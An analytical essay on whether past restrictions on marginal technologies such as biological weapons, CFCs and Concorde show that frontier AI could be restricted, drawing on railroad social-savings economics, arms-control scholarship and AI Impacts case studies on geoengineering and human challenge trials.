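# Do past restrictions on marginal technologies show that an economically central technology can be restricted?

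## The four precedents and what "marginal" means

Technological restraint means choosing not to develop or deploy a technology, or choosing to limit it, when at least one actor has reason to want it. Governments exercise restraint through laws and treaties, professions through norms, and firms through their own decisions. The subject has drawn new attention because some researchers and legislators want to slow or limit frontier AI and look to history for signs that this is possible. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time and the work to build more capable ones. Matthijs Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists a surprising number of technologies that states delayed or left unbuilt, from radiological weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas also warns that AI lacks several of the features that made earlier restraint easier.

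Four cases recur in this debate.

- **Biological weapons.** The United States renounced them in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bound every state that joined it to do the same.
- **Blinding lasers.** In 1995 the parties to a United Nations convention on conventional weapons adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. It took effect in 1998 and left other military lasers, such as rangefinders, alone.
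- **Supersonic airliners.** The US Congress stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and American regulators closed the country's land area to civil supersonic flight two years later. Air France and British Airways retired Concorde in 2003 without a successor.
- **CFCs.** Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut these ozone-destroying chemicals, which industry used in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

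Sceptics object that these cases are weak evidence about AI. An army without germ weapons still had bombs and missiles, an airline without Concorde still had the Boeing 747, and a refrigerator maker without CFCs could use another coolant. On this view, governments gave up things they could do without. Frontier AI is supposed to be different because many people expect it to raise output across the whole economy and decide military contests, with no comparable substitute. A state that abstained would then fall behind one that did not. If the sceptics are right, the four cases show only that states can give up marginal goods, and more cases like them would add nothing.

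### Total, forgone and capturable value

Much depends on what "value" means, and people in this debate conflate three kinds. A coolant's total value, for example, is everything people gain from it compared with having no coolant at all, which includes most of the modern food supply. Its forgone value is what people lose by switching to the best available substitute, which might be a few dollars per refrigerator. Its capturable value is the part of the benefit that a firm or state able to make the coolant can keep for itself, for instance as profit.

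A government deciding whether to give up a technology should consider the forgone value. Total value is nearly always larger, so quoting it makes any restriction look ruinous. Capturable value matters because it determines how strongly anyone is tempted to build the technology. The difference between total and capturable value complicates the case studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* One of them is geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, which AI Impacts says could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost about a thousandth as large. But most of that benefit would be spread around the world, and whoever paid for the project would keep little of it. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty over who could gain the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show resistance to a strong temptation. It expects the value of AI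 to be easier to capture.

In this report, a marginal good is one whose forgone value is small for those who give it up. An economically central technology is one whose forgone value is large relative to national income or military power, because much else depends on it and its substitutes are poor.

A "general-purpose technology" is different from a "central" one, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), with the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as their examples. By their definition, most sectors use such a technology, it has room to keep improving, and it makes research in the sectors that use it more productive. They called this last feature "innovational complementarities". A better chip makes it worthwhile to invent a better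 medical scanner, and demand for scanners makes it worthwhile to improve the chip. The definition doesn't mention substitutes, so a technology could be general-purpose and still have a modest forgone value if the next best alternative were nearly as good.

### Measuring forgone value: American railroads

Economic historians have a standard way to estimate forgone value, which they call social savings. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, defines it as the extra amount society would have to pay to do what it did with an innovation, without it:

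social saving = (unit cost with the best substitute − unit cost with the technology) × quantity

In Leunig's example, a million people pay $8 for something that used to cost them $10, so the social saving, the amount by which society is better off, is $2 million. Dividing the social saving by national income gives a share that can be compared across countries and periods.

Robert Fogel devised the method in the early 1960s to find out how much railroads had mattered to the American economy. Historians had regarded them as indispensable. Fogel pointed out that the presence of railroads everywhere did not prove this, because a railroad only slightly cheaper than a canal, and otherwise identical in service, would have taken all the traffic while adding almost nothing to national income. Their importance depended on how much cheaper they were than the alternatives, so Fogel asked what it would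 have cost to move the freight they carried in 1890 between the same places by other means.

The estimated saving from railroads depended on what would have carried the freight instead. If horse-drawn wagons had been the only alternative, the saving would have exceeded a third of national income. But the United States also had rivers and canals. For farm products travelling between regions, with water transport as the substitute, the saving came to about 1% of national income. Fogel then added shorter hauls, extrapolated to all other freight, and put the total at no more than 4.7% of gross national product, or somewhat over $550 million in an economy of about $12 billion. The one-third and 4.7% figures are for the same railroad, cargo and year, and differ only in the assumed substitute.

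A technology can therefore be marginal in one country and central in another. Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of the Contribution of a New Technology*, collected estimates of the social savings from railway freight in several countries. They were 26% of national product for Argentina in 1913 and 31.5% for Mexico in 1910, compared with the 4.7% for the United States. Countries gained a great deal from rail if they had relied on roads, but little if they had already developed water transport.

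Later work corrected these numbers in both directions. The formula multiplies the cost gap by the quantity people shipped with the technology, which assumes they would have shipped just as much at the higher price. They would have shipped less, so the formula overstates the loss, and the error grows with the cost gap. Leunig calculates that when a technology cuts a price by three-quarters, and demand responds in proportion to price, consumers actually gain only 46% of the social saving. Fogel accepted the criticism and reckoned that allowing for this response would lower the agricultural estimate by 28%.

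The correction in the other direction may be much larger. Fogel counted only savings on transport. Paul David objected in 1969 that cheap freight also let other industries grow and reach a more efficient size, and Albert Fishlow, who had made similar estimates for an earlier date, argued that the true figure for 1890 was at least 10%. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) estimates an effect of this kind. Fogel's method assumes that the last worker or ton of iron a factory takes on is worth exactly what it costs. Using county records from the US Census of Manufactures, Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that factories spent on average only about 80 cents on inputs for each dollar of revenue. Extra inputs were therefore worth more than they cost, and whatever led factories to expand produced a surplus that Fogel's measure leaves out.

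Their estimate of the loss without railroads depends heavily on what happens to population. Holding population at its 1890 level, they find that productivity would have been 5.5% lower. This is in addition to the direct transport loss, for which they use Fogel's figure of 2.7%. That figure is below the 4.7% ceiling and consists largely of the value of abandoned farmland. Together, the two losses are about three times the 2.7%. If people had instead stayed away until the remaining workers were as well off as before, population would have been about two-thirds lower and productivity 27% lower. With a third fewer people, the productivity loss would have been 14%.

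The 27% is an extreme case, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg expect the truth to lie between the extremes. The calculation also holds living standards constant and lets the population shrink. A government that cares only about its residents' welfare might therefore accept this loss, but one that cares about national power would not, since a country with a third of the people can only field a much smaller army. So even for a technology as thoroughly studied as the railroad, estimates of forgone value range from a few percent of national income to more than a quarter, partly depending on what the government wants.

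The owners of the railroads received little of this gain. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that investment in railroads returned 48% a year to society and that the companies captured 7% of that return. Crafts reports that British railways returned about 15% a year to society and about 5% to their investors, with competition keeping fares down. Investors built the lines anyway, so a technology can evidently get built even if its investors capture only a small share of the return, provided that the total is large enough.

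### Why a small share can hide a large dependence

Few technologies have had a Fogel. A common shortcut is to look at how much people spend on a technology and infer that an industry with 2% of the economy can matter only about 2% as much as the whole. There is a respectable argument behind this. Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, a small change in one industry's productivity affects total output in proportion to that industry's sales:

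% change in output = (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × % change in the industry's productivity

If oil producers with sales worth 2% of GDP become 1% less productive, GDP falls by 0.02%. This calculation doesn't require information about supply chains or substitutes. In a competitive market, buyers use a good until one more unit is worth only its price, so its sales reflect the value of having slightly more or less of it.

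The weak point is the word "little". *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares Walmart with electricity production. Each has sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so by Hulten's theorem equal shocks to the two should do equal harm. This is implausible for large shocks, because shoppers who lose Walmart can go to another store, while a factory that loses power has to stop.

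Baqaee and Farhi trace the difference to how an industry's share of spending changes as supply shrinks. If buyers can't easily switch to something else, they bid up the price of the scarce good, so its share rises and each further cut does more damage. The share falls, and further cuts do less damage, when switching is easy. Averaging the share before and after the shock therefore gives a better estimate.

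They apply this to the oil crises of the 1970s. Crude oil rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to $31 after the second round of supply cuts in 1979, and spending on it rose from 1.8% of world GDP to 7.6%. Production fell 13% relative to its earlier trend. The simple rule uses the original share, which gives a loss of world output of 1.8% × 13%, or 0.23%. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7%, gives 0.61%, so the simple rule misses more than half of the loss. Baqaee (2025) adds, in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, that the same cut in supply would have hurt the world economy four times as much in 1980 as in 1972.

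Even the corrected loss is well under 1% of output. But a 13% cut is small compared with a ban, and this kind of approximation does not work for the removal of an entire industry. A textbook model gives a rough idea of the effect of larger cuts. The model assumes that one input takes 4% of spending, as electricity does, and that the supply of everything else stays fixed. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which buyers shift between the two when their relative price changes by 1%. The table gives the loss of output for three values of that elasticity.

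| Cut in the input | Easy to replace (elasticity 2) | Middling (elasticity 1) | Hard to replace (elasticity 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 11% |
| 90% | 5.4% | 8.8% | 78% |
| 100% | 7.8% | 100% | 100% |

For a cut of a few percent, the three columns would be almost identical, and an observer looking at sales could not tell them apart. With a 90% cut, one economy has a bad recession and another collapses. The bottom row is partly an artefact of the model, since people did live without electricity. Still, the model explains why an industry's revenue, including AI's, is weak evidence of how much the economy would lose without it.

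Inputs are also easier to replace when people have longer to adjust. The very low elasticities that Baqaee and Farhi use in their model of the American economy describe shocks lasting one to four years. Over decades, firms can redesign their products and inventors can look for a replacement. A replacement that someone develops because a restriction is in force, or seems likely, is an induced substitute. Fogel included a hypothetical one in his calculation. He studied maps of the terrain and argued that, without railroads, Americans would have found it worthwhile to dig another 5,000 miles of canals. How much these canals would have helped is still in dispute. In *Amplified Gains from Transportation*, Hornbeck (2025) estimates the loss at 24% of GDP with the extra canals and 27% without them.

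It is risky to judge a precedent by how things turned out, because a ban can itself lead to better substitutes. A technology may then look marginal today even though the governments that signed the ban expected to lose a lot by it. The test for the four precedents is therefore whether biological weapons, blinding lasers, supersonic airliners and CFCs looked marginal to the people who gave them up, given what those people could have known beforehand.

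Even if they did, governments may at other times have restricted something economically central and borne the cost, in which case the sceptics' conclusion would not follow. So it also matters whether governments have ever done this, and how long the restrictions lasted.

How much people would give up under a restriction on AI also depends on what it covers. They would lose far more from a ban on every use of machine learning than from a limit on training models beyond a certain capability, with existing models still in use. The limit on training is a partial restraint, meaning that it restricts one use, form or level of a technology and permits the rest. The value forgone is the difference in value between the models people would have had and the ones they could keep, which may be large or small whatever AI as a whole is worth.

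## The view that only marginal goods are ever given up

In full, the sceptics' argument has four premises:

1. Actors give up a technology only when its forgone value to them is small.
2. In every case where restraint succeeded, the forgone value was small.
3. In every case where the forgone value was large, restraint failed.
4. The forgone value of frontier AI is large, because its benefits come quickly and nothing else can replace them.

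If all four premises hold, states and firms will not give up frontier AI, even though they gave up CFCs. Premise 1 is a general rule, premises 2 and 3 are the historical evidence for it, and premise 4 applies it to AI. The rule depends on the word "only". Nobody doubts that governments give up things they can easily replace, but the sceptics claim that governments never give up anything else.

### The argument from economic value

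Mechanize, a company that wants to automate every job in the economy, maintains that someone will do this whether or not Mechanize does. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the case in *The future of AI is already written*, where they compare civilisation to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. Much of their evidence is that inventors often come up with the same thing independently once the prerequisites exist. In 1876, lawyers for two rival inventors filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium. An inventor who holds back therefore usually leaves the invention to somebody else. This is a good reason not to expect much from one firm's restraint, but it is weaker evidence about a law that binds all firms at once.

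Barnett and colleagues then consider technologies that people seem to have stopped, such as nuclear power. They argue that governments could restrict reactors without losing much because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity at nearly the same cost. They say the "true test" is a technology that does something nothing else can, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and kept despite international efforts to limit them. They also mention failed attempts to control printing, industrial machinery and encryption.

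They concede that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but they argue that it pays off too slowly to count. Even a fully developed technique would take decades or centuries to give a country a real advantage, and cloning has been feasible for only about one generation. They expect AI, by contrast, to raise productivity in nearly every activity, so that a country without it would soon fall far behind.

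By this point their claim is narrower. They first say that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, but later say only that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They also concede that governments may be able to delay such a technology or regulate its use. This is a large concession, because a ten-year delay to frontier AI, or a lasting limit on some uses of it, would be consistent with their conclusion, and some advocates of restraint ask for no more than this.

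Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023, with Michael Bhaskar) that almost every foundational technology becomes cheaper and easier to use and eventually spreads everywhere, a pattern he calls a "seemingly immutable law". According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the book counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, all of which spread around the world. Suleyman considers moratoriums on AI unlikely because it is hard to see what would persuade a state or a company to unilaterally give up something of such strategic and commercial value. He still wants AI to be contained, however. The first chapter ends by saying that containment seems impossible but must be possible, and the book goes on to propose ten steps towards it.

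Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, raises two objections to this history. First, Suleyman counts Japan's exclusion of foreign technology as a failure because it ended, but it lasted almost 300 years, and someone who hoped to delay frontier AI by a decade would call that a success. Second, different forces drove earlier general-purpose technologies. A handful of very large companies build frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China, whereas individual tinkerers developed many of the earlier technologies, and some are older than the state itself.

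It is unclear whether this second difference makes restriction easier or harder. A government can find and regulate a few large companies more easily than scattered tinkerers, but large companies have more money to fight regulation. The difference still weakens the case for premise 3. There is no record of anyone trying to ban fire, so its spread cannot show that bans fail.

In a comment under the essay, Mikhail Samin, who wants a worldwide ban on AI that could kill everyone, criticised Harrison's precedents, including CFCs, nuclear weapons, genetically modified crops and geoengineering. Samin argued that none of them involved companies ready to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that policymakers saw as uniquely important for competitiveness. Samin thought AI was more like railroads, and that campaigners would have to make it look more like CFCs to policymakers,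 which would require a clear scientific consensus about the danger. Harrison replied that the stakes had sometimes been high. For example, the German government reversed a 2010 law that let nuclear plants run for longer and was worth about €73 billion to energy companies. But Harrison agreed that AI is more strategically important than the other cases.

The comparison with railroads is less clear than it sounds, because estimates of the value lost by forgoing railroads vary widely. But Samin's point was mainly about how a technology looks to policymakers. That is the right basis for predicting what governments will do, because they act on the value they expect, not the value economists calculate a century later.

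### The argument from military value

Strategists made a similar argument about weapons long before anyone applied it to AI. In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray concluded that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant". Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control*, summarises the reasoning: countries need to limit their weapons when they are hostile to each other, but that hostility keeps them from agreeing. Once relations improve they can agree, but by then the weapons are much less of a threat, so the agreement hardly matters. Gray based this on the arms control efforts of the 1920s and 1930s and on the nuclear talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies it to China and Russia today. He argues that both want to replace the existing world order, so neither will accept meaningful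 limits on the forces it is building to do so.

Gray's argument resembles the sceptics' argument about AI, but Gray attributes the failure of restraint to the parties being enemies, whatever the weapon is worth. If Gray is right, advocates of an AI agreement would need to find a case where rivals gave up something valuable together, not just one where a single government did.

Others have replied to Gray. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, point out that the United States and the Soviet Union concluded several successful treaties despite their hostility. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* adds that causation runs both ways, because working towards restraint can improve relations. Sibylle Bauer accepts that the record is mixed but argues that arms control is still useful, partly because it now includes softer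 measures such as exchanging information.

Two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, come closer to the sceptics' premise 1. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), Watts examines thirteen kinds of weapon, from poison and crossbows to nuclear arms, to find out why states accepted legal limits on some and not others. He suggests that effectiveness may be the most important factor, and that states have rarely given up a truly effective weapon for humanitarian reasons.

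In Watts's account, a weapon can be effective because it reaches enemies who were previously out of reach. Governments agreed in 1899 to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify its 1907 renewal, and it did little to restrict bombing in later wars. A weapon can also be effective because it wins wars, as nuclear weapons did in 1945. Chemical weapons did neither well, since they could drift back onto the troops who released them and had not decided the outcome of the First World War. After that war, states quickly agreed to a qualified ban on their use.

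Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, combines Watts's factors with a similar list from her own research into twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. The first two are that the weapon is ineffective and that other means can achieve a similar objective. Crootof argues that states gave up little when they banned blinding lasers, because armies could still use lasers to aim and to dazzle an enemy temporarily. She then applies the list to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves, and finds that only one condition, pressure from campaigners, favours a ban. But like Barnett and colleagues, she leaves room for partial restraint, since states may be willing to regulate weapons they refuse to ban.

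Scharre and Lamberth, who reviewed this work, report that Watts and Crootof both treat effectiveness as arguably the most important factor. They agree that most successful bans have covered weapons of limited use, but call it "oversimplified" to conclude that states can never ban a weapon with military value. Governments weigh a weapon's usefulness against its horrors and against their wish to keep it out of their enemies' hands. A government may therefore agree to give up a useful weapon if its enemies give it up too. Premise 1 includes what an actor loses through restraint but omits what it gains.

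Thirteen kinds of weapon are also too few to separate the effects of a dozen factors, especially when the factors overlap. For example, armies tend to buy effective weapons in large numbers, and Watts lists wide deployment as a separate reason why states resist a ban. When states refuse to give up such a weapon, we cannot tell from the record how much of their resistance is due to its value and how much to the money and training they have already invested in it.

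### Three versions of the claim

People who say that "only marginal goods are ever given up" may mean any of three things.

| Claim | What it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on central technologies always fail | Premise 1 without exceptions | One lasting ban on a central technology |
| The precedents are no evidence about AI either way | Premises 2 and 4, and nothing but value in doubt | A precedent that looked costly beforehand, or one that tested something else AI would need |
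| Bans on central technologies are harder | A weaker premise 1, as a tendency | Costly restrictions succeeding as often as cheap ones |

Of these, only "always fail" rules out a ban on frontier AI when combined with premise 4. It is close to what Barnett and colleagues believe, apart from their concession about delay and regulation, but its historical support is thin. Premises 2 and 3 are less independent than they look, because if every success involved a marginal good, then no attempt to restrain a valuable one has succeeded. That would also be true if nobody had seriously tried. Supporting "always fail" therefore requires a list of serious attempts that failed because the technology was valuable and not, say, because nobody could detect cheating.

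Barnett and colleagues offer four such failures: nuclear weapons, printing, machinery and encryption. Even if all four qualify, they do not establish a law. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple estimate for someone who starts with no idea of the odds, puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at

(successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2)

With no successes in four attempts, this comes to 1 in 6. The real figure could be higher or lower, especially because Barnett and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate failure.

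The evidence for premise 4 also doesn't fully support it. Suleyman, like Barnett and colleagues, describes what a country would lose by abstaining while others went ahead. If a country gave up frontier AI together with its rivals, it would still lose growth and medical advances, but it would not fall behind its rivals. It would therefore forgo less value, and perhaps much less if military advantage was the main attraction. The rivals might not trust each other to comply, but then the obstacle would be distrust, which the value of AI would make worse.

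The claim that the precedents are no evidence at all is closer to Samin's worry that campaigners will learn the wrong lessons from them. Evidence should change someone's mind only if it is more likely on one view than on another. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that governments can restrict central technologies. If the four successes were 90% likely whether or not governments can do this, because marginal goods are easy to give up anyway, the sceptic should stay at 10%.

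But the precedents did not test only whether governments would part with something valuable. They also tested whether rivals could agree on a text, define what they were banning and keep to it for decades, and governments that were bad at all this might have failed even with marginal goods. Suppose, then, that the successes were only 60% likely if governments cannot restrict central technologies. The sceptic's estimate should rise to about 14%:

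(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.14

These numbers are only illustrative. They show why a precedent with a small forgone value is usually weak evidence, but not worthless.

The claim that a central technology is "harder" to restrict requires the least support, because premise 1 only has to hold as a tendency, with exceptions. The work on weapons also supports this claim. Watts writes that states "rarely" give up effective weapons, and the conditions Crootof identifies only make a ban "more likely" to succeed. But the claim doesn't specify how much harder such a restriction is, and a government could accept it and still think a restriction on frontier AI worth attempting.

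### Could anything refute it?

Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, argues in *Technocalvinism* that no evidence could count against Mechanize's position, because Barnett and colleagues infer a technology's importance from what happened to it. On this reasoning, if people could have developed a technology and did not, it cannot have been decisively important. Any technology that people manage to stop then counts as a marginal good because it was stopped, so premise 2 can never be false.

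Drago also objects to arguments that rely on an unlimited future. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. A determinist could answer that wheeled transport eventually reached Mexico. But without a time limit, a determinist could give the same answer about any technology that anyone has declined to use.

The charge is partly right. Barnett and colleagues do give some reasons that don't depend on the outcome. Anyone could have compared the cost of nuclear electricity with that of coal before governments restricted reactors, and the atomic bomb's destructive power was obvious after the first explosion. Even the argument about cloning rests on how long the benefits would take to arrive, which people could have worked out in advance. But Barnett and colleagues never specify how large an advantage must be to count as overwhelming, how soon it must come to count as quick,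 or how long a ban must last to count as a success. A sceptic can therefore always set these limits to exclude the next counterexample.

A commenter on Harrison's essay suggested that people overlook successful protests because, in hindsight, the technology seems to have been doomed anyway. The commenter added that successful protests probably end sooner than failed ones, which may go on for years. Harrison agreed about hindsight and thought longer campaigns might come to mind more easily. Both effects would make premises 2 and 3 look better supported than they are.

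Researchers should measure a technology's value by what people expected at the time, using evidence such as sales forecasts, military assessments, the prices of substitutes and the money investors had committed. They also need to decide beforehand what counts as a large value and how long restraint must last, and to judge failures by the same standard as successes. Premise 2 then becomes a factual claim that would be false if governments had given up even one technology they expected to be very valuable.

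Estimates made at the time have their own biases. Manufacturers have a reason to exaggerate the cost of a ban, and a government that has already decided to abandon a weapon has a reason to call it useless. Uncertainty about a technology's value can also make a restriction less likely. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, judged a treaty on such weapons unlikely in the near future, especially because of uncertainty about how effective they would be. A state may keep a technology of unknown value in case it proves decisive, so it helps to know the highest estimates as well as the typical one.

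Measuring value in advance also changes the comparison with AI. Premise 4 is largely a forecast of what frontier AI will be worth, and sceptics often compare it with what the abandoned technologies turned out to be worth. Almost any abandoned technology looks small by that measure, partly because nobody went on to develop it. It makes more sense to compare the AI forecast with what people expected of those technologies at the time. Premise 2 still holds if the governments, airlines and armies that gave them up expected little from them. But if some of them expected a great deal, the sceptics lose much of their evidence, even if those hopes were mistaken.

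## The view that valuable technologies have been held back too

Some researchers reply to the sceptics by denying premise 1. They agree that people are keener to build a technology the more it is worth, but they think that a profession's ethics, a regulator's caution or a government's doubts about its promoters' claims can sometimes outweigh that value. If they are right, valuable technologies will usually go ahead, but no level of value guarantees it, and the exceptions may be large.

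AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looked for exceptions. Jeffrey Heninger wrote the case studies and Rick Korzekwa drew the general lessons. The three cases were nuclear power, solar geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa puts the value at stake in the three cases at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars. For comparison, the world was then spending about $2 trillion a year on defence.

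### Solar geoengineering

Heninger's study covers stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release particles about 20 kilometres up to reflect a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet similarly. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger estimates the mid-century benefit at the $1–10 trillion a year mentioned earlier and the direct costs at $1–10 billion. Side effects, such as reduced solar power and perhaps slower crop growth, might cost another $100 billion a year or less.

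Opponents worked at three stages: publication, outdoor experiments and deployment. Success at one stage blocks the later ones. Before 2006, a taboo among climate scientists limited publication on the subject to one or two papers a year. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen then broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. Experiments remained difficult because most climate scientists opposed them, the United Nations climate panel did not recommend them, and government funders rarely paid for them. When researchers proposed an experiment, environmental groups campaigned against it.

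The best-known example is SCoPEx, a Harvard project whose researchers planned to test their equipment over northern Sweden in 2021 without releasing any particles. According to Harrison, Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, published a protest letter, and Harvard's advisory committee put the test on hold about a month later. Temple reported in MIT Technology Review in June 2026 that the team abandoned the project in early 2024, after the Swedish government had also intervened. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reports that the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a test of a machine that sprays sea salt to reflect sunlight, also in 2024. Stopping these tests did not require a treaty or a national ban.

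Heninger's cost figure now looks low. ECGI's *Cooling the Planet on Credit* suggests $10–20 billion a year at scale. The Debrief describes a projection of about $10 billion a year per degree of cooling, and a Columbia University team's warning that such projections ignore practical and political difficulties. Even $20 billion is at most 2% of the global benefit Heninger estimates. The higher costs matter much more for a single country, because Heninger puts a large country's net gain at only around $10 billion a year.

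The benefit is less certain than the cost. Dakota Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, writes that after six decades of research nobody can say whether the world could ever use the method responsibly. Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Policy*, warn that if the flights stopped suddenly, the hidden warming would return within one to three years, a danger known as "termination shock". Temple adds that no existing aircraft can carry the necessary loads to the necessary height, although *Solar Geoengineering Is Possible with Existing Aircraft, Study Finds*, in Scientific American, covers a study suggesting that commercial jets could carry out a version of the method.

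So governments have not yet given up trillions of dollars a year. Most of that value lies decades ahead, and even an enthusiastic government could have gained little of it by now. Korzekwa is not surprised that nobody has deployed geoengineering, because it would work within months or years and the costs of warming are not yet very high. But Korzekwa is struck by how little research there has been. Geoengineering is therefore good evidence that scientists and campaigners can hold back research, but much weaker evidence that anyone can make a large country give up a benefit it could already have.

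The restraint is also weakening. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate intervention in the climate. According to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026), hundreds of researchers had called for an end to public funding of research on such intervention only a few years earlier. David Keith, who led SCoPEx, now runs a programme at the University of Chicago that studies aircraft and particles. He told Temple that the programme plans no field experiments, but also that the evidence favours starting deployment slowly and carefully.

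Private money has arrived too. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that the start-up Stardust hopes to sell its particles to governments. Several of its staff are among the authors of *From Particles to Policy*, where they call deployment premature and propose outdoor trials that would begin with minuscule quantities. A smaller company, Make Sunsets, has been releasing sulphur from balloons since 2022, less than 10 grams per flight in its early launches, and sells "cooling credits" to pay for it. It had 13 months of cash left in December 2026, according to Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

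### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and see who falls ill. In a challenge trial, they deliberately infect the volunteers, so they need fewer people and less time. In a study for AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* series (2023), Heninger estimates how much time challenge trials could have saved during the Covid-19 pandemic. Pfizer and Moderna began their final trials in July 2020 and took about four months. Heninger estimates that challenge trials could have taken two. A riskier plan, which Heninger calls very speculative, would have skipped all preparation in March 2020 and exposed volunteers to people who were already sick, which might have saved six months.

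To value the two months, Heninger starts from an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion over 25 months. If the losses were spread evenly, two months would have cost $0.8–1.8 trillion and killed about 100,000 Americans. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying the dollar figure by four gives a global loss in the trillions.

The largest weakness of Heninger's estimate is the assumption that an earlier vaccine would have prevented two months of deaths at the pandemic's average rate. Heninger also compares American deaths in the years before and after vaccines arrived, which gives only 20,000 lives saved for the same two months. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* describes another estimate, that challenge trials would have brought licensing forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of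 life.

The two-month saving is doubtful. Before a challenge trial, researchers must manufacture the virus to medical standards and find a dose that causes only mild illness. Heninger says this usually takes at least 12 to 18 months and could take as few as eight. Eight months from March 2020 is November, when Pfizer published its results. Saving two months would therefore have required preparing about twice as fast as Heninger's minimum, or starting before anyone knew there would be a pandemic. An ethicist quoted in *Vaccine Challenge Trials Present Ethical Issues to IRBs, HRPPs* adds that developers would still have needed safety data on older people, which ordinary trials produce. A British team ran the first Covid challenge trial, with 36 young volunteers. According to Rohrig and Eyal, in *A new day for human challenge trials?*, it published the results in March 2022, long after the first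 vaccines were in use.

Heninger attributes the delay mainly to institutional review boards, the ethics committees that must approve medical research in the United States. Congress created the system in 1974 after a series of scandals, including the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Researchers can't appeal a board's decision. But Heninger doesn't cite any proposal from Pfizer or Moderna that a board rejected, so it is hard to tell how much the boards prevented and how much the companies never wanted to try.

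Challenge trials have not disappeared either. Heninger writes elsewhere that regulation has reduced them to "almost non-existence", but Korzekwa counts at least 60 between 1970 and 2018. They are now standard for testing vaccines against malaria and some other diseases, according to Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery*. This is a case of slowing a technology, as Heninger's own study acknowledges.

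### How other forces can outweigh value

The case studies are more useful for explaining how restraint works than for measuring what it cost. Korzekwa and Heninger describe four mechanisms.

Professional norms can make a violation disreputable. Korzekwa guesses that if Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it would have lost its standing among doctors as well as being fined, and might not have survived. Norms work best in a small profession, where a few respected people decide what is acceptable and have influence across borders. That also makes norms fragile. After Crutzen broke the norm against geoengineering research, publications on the subject multiplied more than twentyfold within a few years. Korzekwa doubts that a similar taboo could work on AI, because so many people have already built careers in the field.

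Regulators also face lopsided incentives. The public blames a review board if an approved trial kills a volunteer, but gives it little credit if the trial succeeds and doesn't notice a good trial that the board turned down. Suppose a trial has a probability *p* of causing harm. A board that cares only about its reputation will approve the trial if

(1 − *p*) × credit for success > *p* × blame for harm

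If the credit is close to zero, the board refuses even when harm is very unlikely. The number of lives the trial would save does not appear in the inequality. This is a serious problem for premise 1, which assumes that whoever decides on restraint also feels the loss. Politicians do feel some of it, and they can try to overrule a regulator or change its instructions, but they don't always succeed. Heninger notes that the FDA and Pfizer resisted political pressure to approve a vaccine before the November 2020 American election.

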